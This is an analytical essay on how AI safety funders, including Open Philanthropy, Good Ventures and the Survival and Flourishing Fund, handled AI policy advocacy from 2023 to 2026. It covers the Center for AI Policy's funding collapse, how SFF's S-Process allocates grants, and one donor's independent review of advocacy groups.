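In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka argued that concern about reputation had affected much more than the announced exits. He said Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a good project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

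The word "obviously" matters here because a group can be safe and still need explaining. Suppose a program officer finds an outspoken group, looks into it for a month, and concludes that it is careful and will not embarrass anyone. The group might get funded if the officer could explain this to Moskovitz. Otherwise, the sensible thing is to drop the group and look for one that needs no explaining. Under these conditions, a funder can turn away safe advocates without anyone deciding to oppose advocacy.

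Berger announced a higher bar for grants that needed the donors' attention. Moskovitz at first said Habryka was "basically right" that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had strong opinions about work that might harm their reputations or was "weird" in a way that burdened them. He later withdrew the remark because he felt that readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. Habryka's claim that staff turned down anything not obviously safe is an inference. It is hard to test from outside because any such filtering would happen before senior staff approve a grant, and would look like ordinary doubt about a project.

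Habryka had years of experience as a grantee, but he was also an interested party with a grievance. Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programs, and by his account Lightcone could no longer get any. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end.

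Muehlhauser had already disputed some of Habryka's related claims in November 2024, and their sharpest exchange was about conservatives. Earlier that year, Habryka had written on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with such work. Habryka argued that this would push AI policy groups to the left, since any group that worked with Republicans might lose its funding.

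Muehlhauser wrote in his post that he regularly recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders". After a reader pointed out that he had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and nowhere near as strict as Habryka claimed, and that Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work with Republicans, including Horizon's fellowships. He thought the limit should make little difference to anyone's plans, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative groups, and he could not find enough good projects.

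Habryka did not believe that a shortage of projects was the bottleneck. He thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do the work, partly because of choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. The two accounts are more compatible than either man suggested. If people expect the largest funder to refuse them, fewer will start conservative AI policy groups, and a grantmaker looking for such groups will find very few.

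On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was loosening its limits. It would consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", case by case, and would support work on digital minds again. Berger did not think this was a huge change, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. The announcement supports Habryka's claim that a political limit had existed. Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had imposed the limit or was relaxing it, so Habryka's account of the motive remains a guess. Because the limit concerned which side of politics a group was on, it would not have affected a left-leaning or nonpartisan campaign.

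Habryka also claimed that Good Ventures had blacklisted people and groups for their associations, whatever they were working on. Moskovitz partly conceded this in June 2024, when he said that he had needed to cut in "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee. In his LessWrong comment, Habryka listed many organizations, including MIRI, that he believed could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. He marked the comment as partly speculative and offered no evidence that MIRI had applied. Most of the others on his list did research, trained students or ran community projects. If the list was accurate, Moskovitz had withdrawn support from a whole intellectual community, and MIRI might have lost its chance of a grant even if it had never taken up advocacy.

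### Did the press scare the funder off?

Bordelon's article appeared on October 13, 2023, during the period when Habryka thought Moskovitz had changed. It described Open Philanthropy's grantees as a network steering Congress toward remote dangers and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Fortune (2023) retold the story four days later in its AI newsletter and described the influence as covert. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, compiled by a LessWrong user, lists a series of articles by Bordelon on the same theme in late 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic from Bordelon's October article, an ethics campaigner who thought fellows should not work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

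The suspicion of self-interest was awkward for Open Philanthropy because it did have links to the AI industry. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Some critics told Bordelon that government licensing of advanced AI, which several grantees supported, would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden those two companies, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. Funding an open campaign for licensing would have invited the same accusation more directly.

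Some activists suspected that funders held back to stay on good terms with AI companies. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum thread about Bordelon's article, one commenter cited the PauseAI activist Holly Elmore as saying that many institutions in effective altruism, the charitable movement closest to Open Philanthropy, avoided public pause advocacy for this reason. Muehlhauser's later statements do not fit this suspicion well. He wrote that grantees and their staff criticized the leading companies too rarely, and that groups funded on his team's advice regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. A colleague collected examples of such criticism, though two of the people on the list worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even Habryka thought that by 2024 a grantee could criticize OpenAI freely, and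 that criticizing Anthropic was only slightly risky.

The press does seem to have made Open Philanthropy more guarded. In December 2023 Levin said that an "increasingly adversarial environment" limited how openly it could explain its views on advocacy without undermining its partners. Moskovitz made a similar point the following June, when he refused to go through specific decisions because every extra detail gave people something new to attack. (He was thinking mostly of attacks from effective altruists.)

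There is less evidence that bad press changed which AI policy work they funded. Horizon, the main target of Bordelon's article, was still a Good Ventures grantee in November 2024. When Good Ventures announced its exits, a forum user pointed out that most of the recent bad publicity had been about areas it was keeping. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, meaning that a donor with fewer projects attracts fewer attacks.

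His worries also had older sources. The San Francisco episode grew out of a 2019 grant. After FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022, Moskovitz found that outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. Open Philanthropy's caution about outspoken advocates goes back to 2016, when it complained about MIRI's undiplomatic manner. However, one of the main criticisms in Bordelon's article was that the influence was "all kind of hidden", and a funder that took this seriously would have had a reason to pay for more open advocacy.

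## The Center for AI Policy's failure to find funders, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress under its own name for laws against catastrophic risks from AI, and closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Its founders created it in 2023 to influence policy, so it had not pivoted from research, and no donor could complain that it had dropped the work they were paying for. It also had no alignment research to offer donors who disliked lobbying.

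In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) called CAIP an advocacy organization that wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". Thomas Larsen, its first director, had been a technical AI safety researcher. In a letter to a federal advisory committee that October, Larsen (2023) described CAIP as an "advocacy and research organization", but its research was on policy questions such as whistleblower protection and competition with China, and CAIP mostly used it to support its lobbying.

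### What CAIP did in Washington

CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, first published in April 2024. A year later CAIP rewrote it to appeal more to Republicans. The new version would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits, and would have let a small government office block a system's release if the office found the audit unsatisfactory. The bill also covered legal liability, emergency powers and monitoring of advanced chips.

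CAIP did not call for a pause. Jason Green-Lowe, who took over from Larsen as director, wrote that congressional staff tended to respond to talk of a pause or ban with blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. CAIP was invited back when it proposed mandatory audits. It was asking for much less than MIRI, but for more than Congress was seriously considering.

In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about four a week. It also ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill, which reached more than 150 staffers, and brought 14 university teams to Washington to demonstrate AI risks. It endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one of them, a $5 million measure to help DNA suppliers screen their customers.

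Those mostly measure effort. The best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits included strengthening a safety office and protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. Tristan Williams, a former CAIP research fellow who wrote about the closure later in 2025, said of the group's impact that "we don't really know".

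### From easy money to a public appeal

CAIP started with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP registered its first lobbyist in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Bordelon named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a program backed by Jaan Tallinn, as sources of money for CAIP and the similarly named Center for AI Safety. The article treated the two groups together, so it does not establish that Open Philanthropy ever funded CAIP. Williams found no grant to CAIP in Open Philanthropy's public lists.

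Impala, a company that profiles nonprofits for grantmakers, lists CAIP's revenue for its 2024 filing year as $673,200 and its spending as $301,500. No single funder provided half of the income. At that stage, several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's first-year salary took about one hour. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $288,000 in the second half of 2024.

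Green-Lowe hired on the assumption that this would continue. CAIP reached its full size of ten people in January 2025 and cost at least $1.6 million a year to run. Its funding then fell by more than half. In May 2025 he appealed for funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and would have to shut down unless it got more money within 30 days.

Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink CAIP. Salaries and health insurance made up most of its budget, and it had only two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress. He listed five remaining possible sources of significant funding, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even if all five gave generously, the money would barely cover the year, and some of it would arrive months too late.

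The appeal did not raise enough. Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might still revive it. By June it had stopped operating. Green-Lowe maintained the corporation and the website and said he would come back if the group got the money.

Unlike MIRI, CAIP had no large reserves, so one bad year of fundraising was enough to close it.

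### What the donors told Green-Lowe

Green-Lowe named eight institutions and individuals that had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. Impala lists MIRI's Nate Soares as a member of CAIP's board. Green-Lowe said none of the eight had offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

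At least one major donor told Green-Lowe it was trying to estimate CAIP's counterfactual impact, meaning how much difference CAIP had made compared with a world without it. As he understood the method, the donor asked how much good CAIP's favored laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He could not see why this counted against CAIP, because in his view its laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if they did.

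The answer depends on numbers that neither side published. Suppose CAIP's bill would do ten times as much good as a modest one. If CAIP raised its bill's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, and another group raised the modest bill's chance by two points, the other group would have done twice as much expected good. With slightly different guesses, CAIP would have done more. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the estimate depends heavily on what a grantmaker thinks of the lobbyists.

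In its rejection email, which Green-Lowe later published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but expressed "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes", a fairly serious criticism of a lobbying group. It said that CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. It also said that it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups like CAIP, partly because gifts to them get worse tax treatment, and that several other advocacy groups were now doing good work. The email is short and gives no examples.

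Other funders gave different objections, or none. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form rejection in March 2024, when CAIP was still raising money easily elsewhere. One of that fund's managers worried that CAIP was conflating the danger of extinction with the more ordinary problem of unreliable AI, and that it might become less candid to gain influence. Another manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, generally thought political advocacy unpromising and did not think CAIP was getting the results he wanted. His time there may have made him well informed, or he may have carried an old disagreement into his new job. He offered to write a detailed criticism, but Green-Lowe never received it.

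### The complaint about informal grantmaking

Green-Lowe made a broader case against the funders in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argued that they had no written standard for judging whether an advocacy group was succeeding. He didn't know how many meetings, edited bills or press mentions they had expected for the roughly $2 million CAIP had cost. If they had told him in 2023, he might have redirected the work or declined the job.

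Green-Lowe had seen a more formal system in an earlier job, where he helped counties award grants for homelessness services. Judges scored each program against published criteria. For example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. He wanted AI funders to do something similar and explain any decision to overrule the scores.

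One grantmaker objected that groups would game the targets, for example by holding pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too. He was right that applicants need to know what funders want, but a score for meetings would have rewarded CAIP for the part of its work that nobody doubted. A housing program exists to provide apartments, whereas a meeting with a staffer is useful only if it eventually changes a law.

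The funders were also slightly more formal than the complaint suggests. Open Philanthropy published criteria, including track record and strategic judgment, although it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from -5 to +5 and funded those with a high enough average. But applicants could not learn from either system how to get a better result, which was Green-Lowe's main point.

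He blamed part of the problem on who the grantmakers were. From LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, he classified people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He then gave partial credit to people with mixed backgrounds:

| Background | Number | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
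|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close call | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives almost four researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends a good deal on the weights, which Green-Lowe chose himself. He counted a few recent graduates as researchers, and his "close calls" included jobs at Longview that nobody had yet filled. A defender of the funders could use the same table to argue that about half the people on it had, or might have, some political experience. But only one of the 31 was clearly an expert, which is hard to explain away by changing the weights.

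Green-Lowe thought grantmakers with research backgrounds were more comfortable funding research. The preference for research may also explain the backgrounds, since a funder that has already decided to support research will hire people who can judge it. He acknowledged that most of the funders sometimes consulted outside political experts, though he thought many of these were too junior. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, who was not a Washington insider, told CAIP that the decision had rested mainly on insiders' opinions. That supports Green-Lowe's complaint about expertise, but it also suggests that some people in Washington had a low opinion of CAIP.

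### Three explanations from a former employee

Williams offered three explanations for the closure and thought the truth was probably a mixture of them.

The first was that CAIP had not been effective enough. Several people told him that its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which put employees in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in important skills, such as technical expertise. A reorganization helped only partly. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early, including Larsen in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived.

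Williams's second explanation was that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. They worried that a weak group would use up policymakers' limited time for AI safety, or would make the issue partisan and help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. Williams doubted that time was so limited, because a staffer who becomes interested in AI may take more meetings on it. He took the risk that advocacy would backfire more seriously, but pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not careful advocates took part.

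His third explanation was a structural bias toward research. He cited the grantmakers' backgrounds and noted that more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, while none trained them directly for advocacy. He also thought funders favored groups with immediate, concrete results. That is hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's complaint that funders paid too little attention to countable results, of which CAIP had plenty.

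### How much of the money went to advocacy?

Williams wrote that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. He had not done a full calculation, but he had looked through public grant lists and judged that under 2% went to direct advocacy of the kind 501(c)(4) groups do. Because many grants are private, he widened this to a range of 1% to 15%, with 90% confidence. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. Williams applied that to an estimated $800 million a year in total funding and got about $20 million a year for advocacy.

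The headline figure greatly understates the uncertainty. Williams thought total funding could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, and combining the extremes of his two ranges gives anywhere from $4 million to $300 million. His definition is also narrow and would exclude most of MIRI's public communication, because MIRI is a charity and was not mainly lobbying.

The other common figure, three to five researchers for every advocate, is based on headcount instead of money. Green-Lowe went through the websites of organizations working on US AI governance and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He classified people mainly by job title, made what he called snap judgments about who belonged, and shared his list only on request. He left out CAIP's own ten employees because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten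 as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1 to one. He also left out a large group of British researchers whose work applied to the United States, and including them would have raised it. Williams thought five to one was more realistic but did not publish a count of his own.

Later writers have applied the figure too broadly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives about 3.6 researchers per advocate for "US AI safety", although Green-Lowe had deliberately left out everyone doing technical research. *Stop donating to AI safety research* undercounted Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for policy work. Its author found three by searching for the word "policy", but a commenter quickly named five more, worth over $1 million each, that the search had missed. The author accepted the correction but noted that the additional grants seemed to have gone to charities, not to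 501(c)(4) groups.

A rough calculation suggests that Williams was broadly right. CAIP cost about $160,000 per employee. At that rate, Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would cost about $9 million a year, a little over 1% of $800 million. Even if the true figure was several times higher, direct lobbying received a small share of the money. This does not show that the share was too small, because a dollar of lobbying may do more or less good than a dollar of research. It also does not explain why CAIP in particular failed to find funders.

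### Was it advocacy that donors refused?

The structural explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Grantmakers' backgrounds did not change much between 2024 and 2025, but CAIP's income collapsed. A long-standing preference for research could explain why CAIP never had many potential large donors, but it can't easily explain why donors who had written six-figure checks for lobbying stopped. Something about CAIP, its competitors or the political climate must have changed, and Green-Lowe said that the group's reputation had "quietly plummeted".

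Other advocacy groups were finding money. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes Williams as saying that large Open Philanthropy grants had left the group less short of funds than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in the same round that gave CAIP $288,000. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reported both CAIP's closure and the official launch of a new AI safety advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI.

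Even a funder that liked advocacy did not make CAIP a top priority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulated how its evaluators would have spent extra money. With another $5 million, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $140,000 and CAIP nothing. With another $10 million, CAIP would have received $90,000. The fund made these estimates before the 2025 rejections.

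When Williams began writing about the closure, he assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. He gave more weight to CAIP's own shortcomings after people who knew the funders told him that these were the main source of its problems. His sources were anonymous, and people close to funders may be inclined to defend them. But Williams had worked at CAIP and wanted donors to give more to advocacy, so the conclusion went against his interests. None of his sources thought that CAIP had done more harm than good.

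A commenter on the appeal made the related argument that when every major funder turns down a well-known group, the funders may have heard something that outsiders haven't, and that they have little incentive to publish it. The commenter added that if the funders had liked CAIP but found political grants awkward, they could have referred it to donors with fewer constraints. Green-Lowe replied that he would have accepted specific criticism, but nobody had told him whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic.

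Two other commenters under Green-Lowe's appeal offered explanations, neither with direct evidence. One suspected that hostile press coverage had frightened donors. The other suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies did not want effective regulation, but was not confident that those stakes mattered. Tallinn had helped fund CAIP even though he was an early investor in Anthropic.

CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence that donors refused to fund advocacy in general. It may still show that they were reluctant to fund groups that spoke frankly about extinction and asked for strong laws. Williams thought that no advocacy group was developing such laws after CAIP closed, and several people he spoke to were excited by the idea of a successor. A better-run group with the same message would be a fairer test of what donors would fund.

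## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual backers, 2023 to 2026

In late 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which ran out of money a few months later. SFF was generally more willing than Open Philanthropy to back groups that campaign in public. From 2023 to 2026, SFF recommended about $13 million in its regular grant rounds for organizations that mainly lobby, campaign or try to alert the public and officials to the dangers of AI. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn. The difference between the two funders is partly due to SFF's unusual way of choosing grants.

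### How scores become grants

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders estimate the value of each further dollar to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much of his money each recommender directs. To turn these estimates into grants, software simulates the recommenders taking turns to hand out money, with each slice going where that recommender thinks it would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders look at the result, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their estimates, repeating this until the last meeting. Tallinn can still change the amounts at the end.

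Applicants normally get into a round by receiving an advance called a speculation grant. The people who approve these grants are called Speculators, and each has a budget from Tallinn. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, that budget grows or shrinks with the value the S-Process later places on their choices. An advance normally counts toward the final grant, but a group keeps the full advance if it exceeds the recommended amount. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund got a $600,000 advance and then a recommendation of $420,000, so it was due the full $600,000.

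### Why one enthusiast is enough

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have $100,000 to direct. A blunt campaign group, a research lab and a training program have applied. The recommenders rate how much good each slice of $100,000 would do, from 0 to 10:

| | Campaign group | Lab, first slice | Lab, second slice | Training program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cara | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
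| Average | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

When they take turns, Ann gives her $100,000 to the campaign group, Ben gives his to the lab, and Cara gives hers to the training program. A committee that funded the applicants with the highest averages would give the lab $200,000, the training program $100,000 and the campaign group nothing. The campaign group would also lose a majority vote, two to one.

Ben and Cara cannot veto Ann's choice. They can try to change her mind, object in public, or hope that Tallinn gives her less money to direct or cuts the grant at the end. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but it stayed on the list. The lack of a veto is a weakness if Ben gave the campaign group a zero because he thinks it does harm, since the software handles his zero the same way as one from someone who merely sees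 better uses for the money. Tallinn has said that uncertainty about whether a project helps or hurts comes up repeatedly in SFF's debates.

MIRI's 2025 grant closely resembles the example. That year SFF had a Main Track of six recommenders and two smaller tracks, Fairness and Freedom, of three each. SFF reports that the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 and the Main Track recommended the other $46,000. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were both on the Main Track, so at most $46,000 could have come directly from them. The Fairness Track recommended nothing.

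SFF also tests directly what a committee would do. Since 2024 its software has included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary participant whose estimates are the average of everyone else's. It directed $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, and gave MIRI nothing in either year. The 2025 result is hard to interpret because the Freedom Track may already have given MIRI as much as the average recommender thought useful. That explanation is less plausible for 2024, when MIRI got only $54,000, all from the Freedom Track. But MIRI then had about $16 million in reserves, so even a recommender who admired it might have thought more money would do little.

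### What advocacy groups received

Before the pivot had gone far, SFF mostly paid for research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3.2 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and nothing for MIRI, CAIP or any other group in the table below. The figures for later rounds come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own grant list and include matching pledges:

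| Group | 2023, second half | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | – |
| AI Policy Institute | – | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | – |
| Encode | – | $50,000 | $516,000 | – |
| MIRI | – | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | – |
| Palisade Research | $370,000 | $586,000 | $1,133,000 | $1,842,000 |
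| PauseAI (global and German groups) | – | – | – | $1,535,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | – | – | $468,000 | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | – | $383,000 | – |
| The Midas Project | – | $31,000 | – | – |
| Total | $790,000 | $2,772,000 | $6,514,000 | $3,377,000 |

Choosing the rows takes some judgment. The table leaves out think tanks, a few very small grants, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which got $807,000 in 2026. It also leaves out money Tallinn gave through other channels. Lightspeed Grants, for example, made three grants in 2023 to people calling for a halt to AI development: $88,900 for Holly Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for a similar project and $20,000 for PauseAI.

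Much larger sums went through SFF's Initiative Committee, which gives money without waiting for applications. In 2024 it gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute, and $1.2 million to an AI safety project at the media company HitRecord.

The groups in the table received about 15% of the money SFF recommended in its main 2024 round and 19% in 2025. In 2026 they received only about 5%, because the total grew to roughly $63 million and four of the previous year's larger recipients, including MIRI, were no longer on the list. SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether it rejected these four or they never applied. AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, two research projects housed at MIRI, did receive money in 2026, about $850,000 between them.

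### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn gives the recommenders guidance about his priorities, but they may support work outside it, according to a copy of SFF's FAQ on Granted AI, a directory of grants. SFF said it hoped its largest track in 2026 would support fairness, freedom and "many other values essential for humanity's survival and flourishing", but most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post that sorted the year's 89 recommended organizations, put AI's share at 86%.

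None of this is a stated preference for advocacy over research. How Tallinn divided his money among the recommenders is more informative. SFF expected the Freedom Track, which supported MIRI, to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but it directed $13.99 million. The track also gave about $1 million to a program that trains alignment researchers and $749,000 to a center at the RAND Corporation, so Tallinn may have trusted its recommenders for reasons unrelated to advocacy.

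SFF's lists also don't show all of Tallinn's giving. He has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on his public list of donations, and that the amount he gives depends partly on cryptocurrency prices.

### Two favorable reviews and no further money

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests how convincing people find different messages about AI risk, applied to SFF in 2024 and received a speculation grant. Someone from the group said on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was waiting for SFF's decision before seeking money elsewhere.

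The group later reported that two recommenders had evaluated it positively, but it got no money beyond the advance. It concluded that the amount they recommended must have been smaller than what it already had. An applicant that several recommenders like but rank below others can receive less money than one that a single recommender ranks first. In the earlier example, this could happen if Ben and Cara each rated an applicant a 5 when they also had an 8 and a 7 to choose from.

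SFF also passed on one recommender's worry that the project could leave effective altruism "swamped by normies with high inferential distances", meaning ordinary people who would need a lot of background to understand the movement's ideas. The recommender thought the group might deserve some support, but that others in a strong field had to come first. A forum reader replied that this was exactly the wrong concern, because AI safety needed huge numbers of ordinary people to create political pressure.

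The objection resembles the worry at Open Philanthropy that advocacy could backfire, so not all of SFF's recommenders were enthusiastic about public campaigns. But several recommenders directed money separately, and the one who objected could not stop the others from funding the group. The group lost out because no recommender ranked it near the top.

### Muehlhauser's comparison

In 2026 Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the forum) compared SFF with his own team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, while explaining why the team needed more staff. He expected new employees to spend much of their time on strategy and on "active grantmaking", which means working out what a field is missing, sketching an organization that could fill the gap, and recruiting someone to found it. As far as he knew, SFF made nearly all its grants by responding to applications, which takes far less time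 and knowledge.

That was not quite right about SFF. In 2024 its Initiative Committee gave about $16.6 million without applications, compared with $19.9 million through the main round. But the committee mostly funded existing organizations, whereas Muehlhauser was describing a funder that helps create new ones.

This difference matters for a group like MIRI, which comes with its own leaders, message and plan. A funder that designs organizations can get the advocacy it wants, so it has less reason to support an outspoken group whose plan it would have written differently. Muehlhauser's examples of areas that needed a strategy included "strategic communications", so his team was not ignoring public persuasion. SFF cannot commission groups in the same way through its main round, but it can fund a group that nobody at Coefficient Giving would have designed.

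Muehlhauser did not recognize many of the groups in SFF's latest round. He said his team had happily funded many of the others. In a few cases he knew something that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choice.

He also explained why a group might still need money even if his team thought it was doing well:

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
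- It could use more money productively, but not productively enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and staff cannot check every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

Sometimes, he added, the group has already won a large grant and the news has not spread. None of these reasons concerns advocacy, so a donor who sees an advocacy group short of money can't assume that Coefficient Giving considered and rejected it. But the list only covers groups his team already liked, and it does not help a donor tell an overlooked group from a rejected one.

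Muehlhauser was fairly sympathetic to MIRI's message. In another comment, speaking for himself, he wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. He thought he and Eliezer Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about such poorly understood technology. He also thought public argument was a small part of the work. Most of the concrete progress he could name, such as chip export controls and a draft European code of practice, had come from dozens of people working for years out of public view. A funder with these views could want MIRI to speak up and still spend most of its budget on other work.

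### A donor who distrusted the largest funder

Individual donors could ignore both institutions and do their own research. In late 2024, Michael Dickens reviewed 28 organizations and published his conclusions on the forum. His top candidates were MIRI, CAIP, PauseAI US, Palisade Research and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. The organizations he would not fund included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, two of the best-known recipients of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants.

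The contrast was partly deliberate. Dickens wrote that, as a rule of thumb, he did not want to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he was 80% confident that it had bad judgment on AI policy. He thought it avoided policy groups that openly prioritized preventing extinction and groups that worked against AI companies. He wanted to fund groups that did both.

One reader found this bizarre, arguing that a funder can make mistakes without its approval becoming a reason to avoid a group. The reader would have been more sympathetic to the simpler argument that work Open Philanthropy ignores is short of money and so a better use of a small donation. Another donor's guide on the forum came closer to that argument when it recommended the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, noting that they got no money from Open Philanthropy. Dickens replied that he treated Open Philanthropy's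 support as only weak to moderate evidence against a group. The rule had hardly affected his choices, because he had looked at what each group did. The reader still disagreed with his premises but accepted that the conclusion was reasonable if they were true.

Other commenters questioned how much an outsider could learn from public information. Dickens had written that MIRI planned to address the general public and not policymakers. Bourgon corrected him, saying that MIRI did both but that its work with policymakers had been less visible. Dickens had also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as mainly a technical research group, and later conceded that this was probably wrong. One commenter said that he should have sent his notes to the organizations before publishing, especially since policy groups often can't discuss their most useful work in public. Dickens had considered doing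 so but decided against it, partly because corresponding with 28 groups would take a long time. Another reader defended him, arguing that groups that choose to keep work secret cannot expect small donors to give them credit for it.

The harshest objection to PauseAI US came from someone at the AI Safety and Governance Fund, another of Dickens's top choices. This person thought the protest group was likely to do more harm than good, and cited a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". The critic said that OpenAI was only helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, and that some protesters felt deceived when they learned this. Dickens had read about the dispute and considered it less serious than the critic did. He judged PauseAI US less competent than an ideal protest group but more competent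 than most real ones.

He gave most of that year's donations to PauseAI US and $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund. These sums are small compared with SFF's, and a review like his matters mainly if other donors follow it.

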